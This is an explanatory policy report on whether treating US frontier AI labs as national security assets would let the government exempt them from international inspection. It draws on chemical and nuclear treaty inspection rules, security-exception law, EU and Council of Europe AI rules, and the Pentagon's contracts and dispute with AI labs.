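# US AI labs as national security assets: defense contracts, nationalization proposals and international inspection

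## How international inspectors reach a private company

Governments sometimes agree to let international officials inspect one another's factories, laboratories and power plants, including privately owned ones. No such agreement covers artificial intelligence, but researchers and some AI executives have proposed one. Their proposals raise the legal question of whether the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, could keep inspectors away from those companies by declaring their work a national security matter.

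If a group of states, including the United States, agreed to limit the largest AI training runs, an international team might ask to visit a data center in Texas where an American company trains its models. The company owns the building and the machines, but the US government would decide whether the team could enter. It could refuse on the grounds that the work inside matters too much to national defense for foreigners to see. That refusal would rest on the exemption argument, the claim that treating frontier AI as a national security matter would let the United States keep it from inspectors.

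Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, software processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. One complete training process is called a training run. People measure the computing power a run uses, known as compute, either by the chips that supply it or by the total number of calculations those chips perform. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips or more for weeks or months, in data centers built for the purpose.

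Proposals for inspecting AI concentrate on data centers, chips and training runs because chips are much harder to hide than a model's weights. The weights are a file, and anyone who holds it can make a copy and hide it. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and the biggest data centers draw as much electricity as a city and show up on satellite images. Inspectors who count the chips at a site and know how long the chips have been running can estimate the biggest training run the site could have carried out. Compute is a crude measure because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it each year, so any compute limit in a treaty would need regular revision.

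As of December 2026, no international inspection regime for AI exists, and whether the US would join one depends on policy as well as law. Three developments since 2024 are the basis for the exemption argument: defense contracts between the US government and the leading AI companies, proposals for a state-run program to build artificial general intelligence, and the Genesis Mission, a national AI science program.

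### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working example of foreign inspectors entering private American premises. It took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. It resembles a possible AI agreement in that the chemical industry makes useful products from substances that could also go into weapons, so inspectors have to look at ordinary commercial plants full of trade secrets. Government sites are also open to inspection, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

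An inspectorate is an international body whose staff check on site whether states keep an agreement. The Convention's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A Director-General leads its staff, the Technical Secretariat, and a group of member states called the Executive Council supervises them.

The OPCW deals with companies through each member state's national authority, a government office. The OPCW says this can be one or two people in a ministry or a separate agency, depending on the size of the country's chemical industry. In the United States it is the State Department. A 1999 executive order by President Clinton, reprinted in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, gave the department that role and put the Commerce Department in charge of obtaining search warrants. BIS does most of the practical work.

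### The company's declaration

The procedure begins with the annual declaration that every member state must make of its relevant chemicals and facilities. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes this rule at the start. The US government gets its figures from companies. A company whose activity exceeds certain quantities files one declaration on the past year and another on what it expects to do in the next year, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

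The quantities depend on the chemical. The treaty has three lists, or schedules, running roughly from substances with little commercial use to substances with a lot. Schedule 1 holds those that states have developed or used as weapons. A fourth category, unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, takes in a good deal of ordinary chemical manufacturing. The rules in BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, current in April 2026, tie the chance of a visit, the warning and the length of stay to these categories:

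| Category | Yearly quantity that opens a site to inspection | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams | 24 hours before the team reaches the country | Set site by site |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours |
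| Unscheduled organic chemicals | More than 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours |

Some companies that declare Schedule 2 chemicals are never inspected, because the threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration. An AI agreement would need its own thresholds. Compute is the obvious unit, because a company knows how many chips a site holds and can estimate how many calculations a training run will take before it begins.

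### Notice and escorts

A routine inspection is a regular visit to a declared site, made without any accusation. The OPCW picks the sites. It chooses Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants at random, weighted by geography and by what it already knows about the declared sites. In an undated presentation, BIS put the year's target at 200 inspections worldwide. A plant in any category but Schedule 1 can be inspected at most twice a year, and Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants across the United States have a combined limit of 20 inspections a year.

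The Director-General announces the visit to the State Department, which under Title 22 must authorize any inspection in the United States. The department must then send the owner a written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, giving the inspectors' names, the date and the reason for choosing the site. BIS separately asks the plant whether it consents, and the plant has four hours to answer.

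The United States also has some say over which inspectors come. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* let a state remove individual inspectors from the OPCW's list, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. The President may object to an inspector as a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and courts may not review the objection.

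Officials from BIS meet the team, lead it to the site and stay with it throughout. An FBI special agent also accompanies the team. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not join them, presumably so that a treaty visit does not also serve as a pollution or workplace inspection. The inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats.

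### If the owner objects

Under the U.S. Code, an owner may refuse consent for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, BIS asks a federal judge for an administrative search warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The government files an affidavit showing that the treaty is in force, that the site has to report data and is open to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure, and that the visit stays within the yearly caps and the time limits. If the affidavit covers these points, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. The government doesn't have to suspect the company of anything, and the judge normally decides without hearing from the company. Anyone who willfully blocks or delays the inspection breaks the law.

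The federal government may not require a company to waive any constitutional right, for purposes of the Convention, as a condition of a contract. A defense contractor can therefore insist on a warrant like any other company.

### The visit and the report

The visit opens with a briefing by the plant's staff, limited to three hours. Inspectors then look over the equipment that makes or handles the chemicals, review production and shipping records, interview employees with an American official present, and ask for photographs and samples. If the team asks to see something unexpected, the leader of the American escorts decides whether the request is reasonable.

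Congress barred inspectors from looking at financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Convention requires it. Inspectors also need the government's permission to see technology covered by the arms export rules, and the company has to point out that technology to the escorts. US law forbids sending any sample to a laboratory abroad, although the Convention lets the team send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories in any country. At an AI lab, research data would include much of what inspectors might want to see, so the list of excluded data would need rethinking before anyone copied it into an AI law.

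Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team reviews its written preliminary findings with the escorts and the plant's staff, and an American representative countersigns them. The inspectors have ten days to write a final report, which they keep confidential and send to the US government for comment. BIS forwards a copy to the company, which gets at least seven working days to respond. The report and the American comments reach the Director-General within 30 days of the visit. If something remains unclear or cooperation was inadequate, the Director-General asks the US government for an explanation. If doubts persist or the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council.

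A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States for compensation. If it makes a plausible case that an inspector or official disclosed proprietary information, the government must disprove it. BIS (2008), marking the hundredth industry inspection in the country, reported no loss of confidential business information. The bureau was praising a program it runs, and companies do not always find out about leaks. Still, a hundred visits without a reported loss is some evidence that foreigners can inspect companies without exposing their secrets.

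### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only the sites that companies have declared. Inspectors can reach other sites through a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit requested by a state that suspects a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state may request one anywhere on another member's territory if it gives its reasons. The Executive Council can stop the visit only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing nor the accused state votes.

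The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It may dispute the boundary of the area that the accuser wants searched, and the talks can run on for days. The treaty requires it to let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. While they wait, inspectors watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave. That makes sense at a chemical plant, but 108 hours would be ample time for a data center's operator to stop a training run and delete its records without anything passing through the gate. Once the inspection begins, it may last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

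The rules in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* apply to a company whether or not it has ever had to declare anything. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the US government must seek a criminal search warrant. A judge can issue one only with probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that someone has broken the law, and must specify the place and things the search covers. Another government's suspicion might not be enough to establish probable cause. The treaty requires a host state to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property, so a country with strong protections against searches can comply while giving inspectors less access than they requested. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so it is uncertain how a court would handle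 such a case.

### Managed access

A host that lets inspectors in does not have to show them everything. Under rules called managed access, it can hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists the permitted measures. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, and log off computers. They may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. They may also open only a set number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to part of a site.

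The host may take any measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not use them to conceal a violation. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report assesses how much access they got and goes to every member state, so the other 192 can see whether the host hid too much.

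These measures suit chemical plants because inspectors can still take a sample from a reaction vessel when every screen in the building is off. In a data center, the computers are what inspectors would need to examine, and logging off the computers would remove most of the evidence. An AI agreement would therefore need other ways for a lab to prove what its chips had been doing without showing how its models work. Managed access also helps inspectors only after the host has admitted them, and US law lets the President deny a chemical inspection altogether on national security grounds.

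## Clauses that let a state refuse inspection on national security grounds

A national security exception allows a state to refuse inspection on security grounds. Some exceptions are part of an international agreement, so the other parties have accepted them and a state has the right to use them. Others exist only in a state's own law, and a state that relies on one to turn inspectors away still breaks the agreement. The United States has both kinds. Its nuclear inspection agreement contains a security exclusion, and its statute on chemical inspections lets the President refuse inspections, a power that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide.

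### The exclusion in the nuclear agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, parts of it very near a research reactor the agency was inspecting. In practice, the agency had visited only the sites Iraq declared. Its member states responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that requires a state to declare more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit some undeclared places. The United States signed its own version in 1998. It took effect on January 6, 2009, according to *Status of Implementation of IAEA Safeguards in the United States*.

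The American version of the protocol reproduces the whole model text and adds two rights for the United States. Article 1.b, the more sweeping, obliges the United States to apply the protocol, "excluding only instances where its application would result in access" by the IAEA to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. The word "associated" extends the exclusion well beyond weapons plants, since an ordinary office or a supplier's drawings can be associated with a weapon. Article 1.c adds a wider form of managed access for the same activities, locations and information.

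Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, stresses that the article starts from a duty to apply the protocol, and that nobody should read the exclusion so broadly that the duty disappears. Nothing in the sentence Hirsch quotes leaves the decision to the United States alone, but the American government has read it that way. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2004), in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, wrote that the United States has "sole discretion" to determine whether an activity qualifies. Two years earlier Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to the agency's head that such decisions were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party." Brill added that the United States would use the exclusion fully and repeatedly.

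The IAEA did not reply to the letter. Committee staff asked its officials in Washington and Vienna about it and found no sign of a bad reaction. Congress then put the letter into the U.S. Code, with a finding that the United States will carry out the protocol according to the letter's principles. An inspectorate that lets a member announce its reading of a treaty, and keeps working under it, has a weak basis for objecting later, even though silence is not formal consent.

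The government mostly uses the exclusion before any inspector arrives, by leaving sensitive sites out of its declaration. Most of the IAEA's access rights apply only to declared places. If the IAEA asks to see somewhere else, the government can refuse, or it can admit inspectors but forbid a particular technique. The department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision alone, under principles that the committee saw only in a classified study. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American warheads, told the committee that the exclusion was for national security and not for national inconvenience. He also said that the government could invoke it without explanation, so the distinction depends on the good faith of the officials who apply it.

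Private companies outside the exclusion do take part. According to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, these companies report their nuclear work to the government, which reviews the reports and sends them to the IAEA after Congress has seen them. If the IAEA picks a licensed site for a visit, the NRC arranges it, and American officials stay with the inspectors to protect classified and proprietary information.

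### The terms that Congress set

The Senate approved the protocol on March 31, 2004, with eight understandings and two conditions that bind the President. The Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) prints them in full. Before completing ratification, the President had to certify that rules for using the national security exclusion would be in force within 180 days. The same deadline covered guidance on managed access, security training at declared sites with national security significance, and an assessment of what inspectors might learn at each sensitive site.

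An understanding also requires the President to notify Congress before adding a location to the declaration and to certify that the addition will not harm national security. Congress then has 60 days to block it. Removing a location for security reasons requires only a notice and an explanation. The Senate was clearly worried about disclosing too much to the IAEA. None of these terms sets a public limit on how much the government may exclude.

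Congress was strictest about environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil, water or air and test it for traces of nuclear work. The method can expose activity that a state has not declared. Hirsch reports that samples from an Iranian workshop that inspectors entered in August 2003 contained traces of uranium enriched to as much as 70 percent. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent.

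Under the U.S. Code, the government may not allow the IAEA to take samples at a location in the United States until the President has made several findings and reported them to Congress. The sampling must be necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activity in a state without nuclear weapons. It must not give the agency access to anything of direct national security significance. The United States must also have had enough opportunity to consult the agency, or have requested the sampling itself. Under the statute, setting a good example for other countries does not make sampling necessary, which is odd because setting an example was a large part of the American case for joining the protocol.

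The same law bars inspectors from any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance and keeps those sites out of the declaration. It does not permit anyone to give the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information.

### Why other governments accepted the exclusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of its peaceful nuclear material, but these five have no such duty. During the negotiations, countries such as Germany and Japan worried that inspections would raise their companies' costs and expose their trade secrets while American competitors were exempt. In response, President Johnson promised in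 1967 that the United States would accept the same inspections of its civilian plants, but not its weapons programs. That promise became a formal agreement in 1980.

Much the same thing happened in the 1990s, when, according to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft protocol because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as American obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed.

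Other governments gave up little by accepting Article 1.b, because without the American offer they would have had no right to inspect anything in the United States. The IAEA also had little to find there, since its main task elsewhere is to uncover hidden weapons work and the United States openly has nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol* reports that Susan Burk of the State Department defended the inspections as a political signal of American support for the system. At the same hearing, a Pentagon official assured senators that the United States could keep inspectors out "anytime, anyplace."

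States without nuclear weapons did not get the exclusion. They may use managed access to protect commercial secrets or sensitive nuclear technology, but the IAEA must still be able to obtain credible assurance that they are not hiding nuclear work. The Senate also avoided attaching a formal reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of a treaty's effect for the state joining it. Hirsch argues that a reservation would have given countries such as Iran a precedent for gutting their own protocols. The American exclusion depends on a special status that the nuclear treaty gives five countries, and no treaty gives any country a comparable status in AI.

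### The President's power to refuse a chemical inspection

Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, part of the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States." The President must use this power in keeping with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons.

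Section 6727 covers private and government facilities, and both routine and challenge inspections. The President can refuse an inspection over a possible threat, even if the site holds no classified information and does no military work, and need not explain the decision or offer the inspectors another way to settle their question. The section does not mention the courts, although the rule on objecting to individual inspectors expressly bars judicial review. Companies cannot invoke the section themselves, so an owner who wants inspectors kept out on security grounds has to persuade the President.

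The Convention contains no matching right to refuse inspection, only managed access once the inspectors are inside. Negotiators agreed to this compromise to address the concern behind section 6727. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber 1994), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then dropped the demand in favor of a British proposal for managed access.

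The Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have added a right of refusal when it joined. A domestic statute cannot create that right under international law, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States signed the Vienna Convention without ratifying it, but the rule is also settled customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined that treaty.

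When a statute and a treaty cannot be reconciled, American courts apply whichever came later. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and Congress passed section 6727 in October 1998, so a judge would follow the statute. A President could therefore refuse an inspection without breaking American law and still put the country in breach of the treaty.

The other members could then restrict the country's rights under the Convention, recommend measures such as limits on trade, and in serious cases take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Rebarber, who opposed the treaty, cited the veto as one reason it would be hard to enforce. The more likely consequence of a refusal is that other members would treat it as evidence of guilt, or refuse inspections themselves.

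The ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories has the same defect, because it prohibits by statute something the Convention allows. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), arms control analyst Amy Smithson expected inspectors to need outside laboratories only rarely, since they bring their own equipment. When they did, however, the analysis could be crucial to showing whether a country had cheated.

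Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors run their instrument in a "blinded" mode at industrial plants, according to Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007). The instrument compares a sample with a database of listed chemicals and their breakdown products and reports only the matches, so an unlisted poison would not appear in the results.

### The quarrel over the clause

People who doubted the treaty as a whole made the case for a refusal power. Rebarber argued that governments determined to cheat would evade even intrusive inspections or not join, while law-abiding countries would open their factories to a large foreign bureaucracy and pay for it. Rebarber proposed a new treaty modeled on the nuclear one, under which the United States could keep chemical weapons and would be exempt from intrusive inspections. Section 6727 gave these critics a small part of what they wanted. Some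 members of Congress also argued that the measures needed to catch cheats abroad would expose military and commercial secrets at home.

A hostile government could request a challenge inspection mainly to look inside an American defense laboratory, and the Executive Council would have little chance to stop it. A President might reasonably want the power to refuse as a last resort. According to Tucker's 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified.

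The critics answered that the treaty already protected secrets well enough. Smithson pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all agreed to its verification measures for that reason. The critics also argued that a refusal power contradicted the promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere on American territory, and that other countries would use the same excuse to refuse American requests.

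Tucker called the clause the most damaging of three American exemptions, along with the sample ban and a sharp limit on how many American plants had to declare their activities. He reported that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the exemptions. He also warned that Iran might exploit the same loophole and that the United States would then be in a weak position to object. He proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power to refuse inspections while in office.

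The evidence of copying is thin, because Tucker did not identify the Indian or Russian measures or say which of the three exemptions they imitated. A better-documented episode supports the general worry. The United States submitted its declaration of chemical plants three years late, and until then inspectors could not make routine visits to American companies. In 1999, European governments, whose plants were receiving most of the inspections, refused to accept more until the United States complied. Tucker wrote that Iran and other countries that had also missed the deadline were happy to use the American delay as an excuse.

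### How often the United States has used the clauses

No President is publicly known to have used section 6727, and there have been few occasions to use it. According to Hirsch, only one operator had refused consent by 2004, after hundreds of visits to American industry. A refusal would matter most in a challenge inspection, but states have left that procedure unused for decades.

Even during the war in Syria, no state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 in April 2018, the OPCW investigated with a fact-finding mission instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory."

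The clause may have had an effect without being used. American officials accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons in violation of the Convention, but the United States never requested an inspection there. Tucker suggested that Washington may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would retaliate by demanding an inspection in the United States. If Washington did fear retaliation, its power to refuse an inspection did not remove that fear, probably because a refusal would have ruined the American case against Iran.

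Uses of Article 1.b are harder to count because the government invokes it whenever it leaves a site out of its declaration for security reasons, and outsiders cannot see how often that happens. Hirsch found that by 2004 the IAEA had carried out only 18 inspections in the United States since 1980, from a list of more than 250 eligible facilities. All the inspections since 1993 took place at the request of the United States, which wanted to show that material it no longer needed for defense was not going back into weapons. Joseph Biden, then a senator, conceded in the ratification debate that the 1980 agreement was "more symbolic than real," according to the Congressional Record.

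The United States rarely needed to refuse inspections because the IAEA rarely asked for them. An AI inspectorate might ask more often, since many of the leading companies are in the United States. The nuclear record is therefore poor evidence of how readily American officials would refuse if inspectors came often and wanted to see the most important sites.

Other nuclear-weapon states also kept limits. Britain, for example, agreed only that it might allow wide-area sampling if the purpose was to detect secret work in states without nuclear weapons. In 2004 Brooks said that the United States was the only one of the five to have accepted the whole model protocol, apart from the national security exclusion. These limits come from the five countries' shared status as nuclear-weapon states, so they do not show that the American clause led others to copy it.

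### Who decides whether a security claim is valid

Lawyers call an exception self-judging if the state that invokes it also decides whether its conditions are met. Section 6727 is self-judging by its wording, because it depends on what the President determines. The United States considers Article 1.b self-judging too. Whether other states must accept such a decision has long been disputed in trade law, which contains the best-known clause of this kind.

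The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 sets the basic rules for trade in goods. Its *Security Exceptions* article lets a government withhold any information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The article also lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to the arms trade and military supplies, or if the government takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

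Governments have long disagreed about how much of the clause the words "it considers" cover. The words might give a state the final say on both whether an emergency exists and how to respond, or only on how to respond once a real emergency exists. Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*, a history of how negotiators drafted the exception, notes that an unprecedented number of security disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) has revived the argument.

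A WTO panel gave the first ruling in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that it considered the restrictions necessary for its security and that the panel had no power to review that judgment. The United States, which was not a party to the case, agreed with Russia about the panel's powers.

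The panel rejected that position. It held that "it considers" applies to a state's choice of measures, not to whether an emergency exists, which is a fact that judges can check. The panel found that there was an emergency because relations between Russia and Ukraine had broken down in 2014 and the United Nations General Assembly had since described the situation as involving armed conflict. It also found that Russia had imposed the restrictions during that emergency.

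The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith. It asked only whether the restrictions were too remote from the emergency to be plausible as protection against it. It found that they were not and ruled for Russia. The panel thereby rejected the idea that a state can decide everything by itself, but a government facing a genuine crisis is unlikely to fail the test.

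The United States still rejects this reading. In December 2022, several WTO panels ruled that its steel and aluminum tariffs, which it had justified on national security grounds, did not meet the conditions of the exception. Washington appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never became binding.

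American negotiators now seek clauses that give judges less to examine. At the August 2025 talks on a plastic pollution treaty, which ended without agreement, the United States proposed letting any party take whatever measures it "considers necessary for the protection of national security." The proposal lists no emergencies or materials. Under the 2019 panel's approach, a court could still ask whether a government was acting in good faith and whether its measures had some plausible connection to security, but the clause requires no outside fact, such as a war, that the court could check.

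A government can bring a WTO case without the other side's consent, but a dispute between members of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. A US refusal under section 6727 would therefore probably go to the members' diplomats, who would weigh the strength of the American explanation along with everything else they wanted from Washington.

### Security exclusions in existing AI rules

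The nearest equivalents in AI are the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Neither sets up an international inspectorate, though the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them. Both exempt national security, in different ways.

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a government agency or a private contractor. According to its preamble, the act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems later used for civilian or police work.

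A government's claim of national security does not by itself exempt an AI system from the AI Act, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets the act. In 2020, in a case about British intelligence agencies, the court ruled that EU privacy law still applied when a state ordered telephone and internet companies to hand over customers' data for national security. The AI Act's exemption covers any kind of organization, which leaves less room for a similar ruling about AI contractors, but a company would still have to show that its system had no other purpose.

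The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed that day. The convention excludes national defense. A member also need not apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests," on the understanding that the member respects international law and its own democratic institutions. "Related to" is a much looser test than the EU act's "exclusively," and the convention has no court of its own to rule on it. If a company sold the same AI assistant to hospitals and to an army, the EU act would still cover the assistant, while a government could leave the army's use outside the convention.

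## What the defense contracts with AI labs bought

American labs already sell the same models to hospitals, banks and the armed forces. People arguing for the exemption can cite the military sales as a reason to treat the labs as part of national defense. The strength of that argument depends on what the Pentagon bought, which was less than one would expect from the headline figures.

### Suppliers, arsenals and controlled companies

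A defense supplier sells goods or services to the military under contract. It keeps its owners, managers and other customers, and it can turn down the next contract. A state-run arsenal belongs to the government. At Watervliet Arsenal in New York, Army employees make cannon barrels in an Army-owned plant. A company can also stay private on paper while the government runs it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance American mortgages, still have private shareholders, but a federal agency has controlled them since 2008.

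The frontier labs with Pentagon contracts are suppliers. The government has compulsory powers over private companies and has bought shares in some, but no known Pentagon AI contract gives it a say in running a lab. It can turn visitors away from an arsenal because it owns the site, but it needs a law or a contract term to keep inspectors out of a supplier's building when the company is willing to admit them.

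### How the labs became suppliers

In January 2024 OpenAI replaced its blanket ban on military uses with narrower rules, which still forbade using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2024 Anthropic began granting selected government agencies exceptions to its own policy, for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

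The first sales went through companies that already had military customers. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, and with Amazon's cloud business. Palantir would offer Anthropic's model, Claude, in its software, running on Amazon servers approved for secret information. On December 4, OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, agreed to work together on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats.

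Much of what is public about Anthropic's defense work comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit the company later brought against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it to support top secret projects.

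The Pentagon made its first direct award to OpenAI on June 16, 2025. According to its notice, OpenAI would build prototypes for both combat and office work by July 2026 for up to $200 million, with only about $2 million committed at the start. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, also capped at $200 million each.

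### What $200 million meant

The OpenAI and Anthropic awards were prototype agreements, which lawyers call "other transactions." Congress created this type of deal to attract companies that avoid ordinary defense contracting. Most federal purchasing rules do not apply, so the two sides negotiate almost everything, including who owns inventions and data. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from the same company without a new competition, provided it held one at the start.

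A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* put the total for the four labs at $800 million, but only if the office used every option in every agreement, which it had not promised to do.

Even the full amount would have been small for these companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, so the ceiling on its contract equaled about a week of revenue. The company had raised $40 billion that March. The $800 million total was also less than 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly $1 trillion. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a nominal $1, which suggests that it valued a presence in government more than the immediate revenue.

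The public descriptions of what the labs had to deliver are vague. The Pentagon wanted help building "agentic" tools, meaning AI that takes actions as well as answering questions, for "a variety of mission areas" that it did not name. OpenAI's examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense. Breaking Defense pointed out that the money was going into widely available commercial technology, whereas the Pentagon has traditionally paid defense contractors to develop custom technology.

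### Use, training and weights

None of the public descriptions mentions paying for a lab's main training runs, which investors and commercial customers financed. Anthropic did do some training for the government. It made Claude Gov for national security users, and when it announced the July award, it planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of extra data and normally takes a small fraction of the compute of the original run.

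That matters for the exemption argument because the AI agreements researchers have proposed would limit the largest training runs, and a lab completes such a run before the Pentagon receives anything. A contract to use the finished model does not turn the earlier run into defense work. Officials could still argue that the run affects national security because of the model it produces, but they could say the same of a lab that had never signed a defense contract.

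No published term gives the government ownership of a model's weights either. In a later dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon complained that the company could alter Claude's weights, which suggests that the Pentagon had not acquired control of them. However, the parties have not published the full agreements, and the law on prototype agreements would have allowed them to negotiate such a right.

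The Pentagon got a good deal of control over the copy of Claude on its own systems. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what anyone types into it. The deployed model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train and supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The California court treated all this as undisputed. Anthropic alone still decided how to train the next model.

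### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

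In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

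Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still collect far more information about Americans than anyone intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

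The Pentagon held that the law and its own commanders should set the limits on military operations, not a private company. Its chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, also said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders indicated that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. If that account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since an officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a company's permission.

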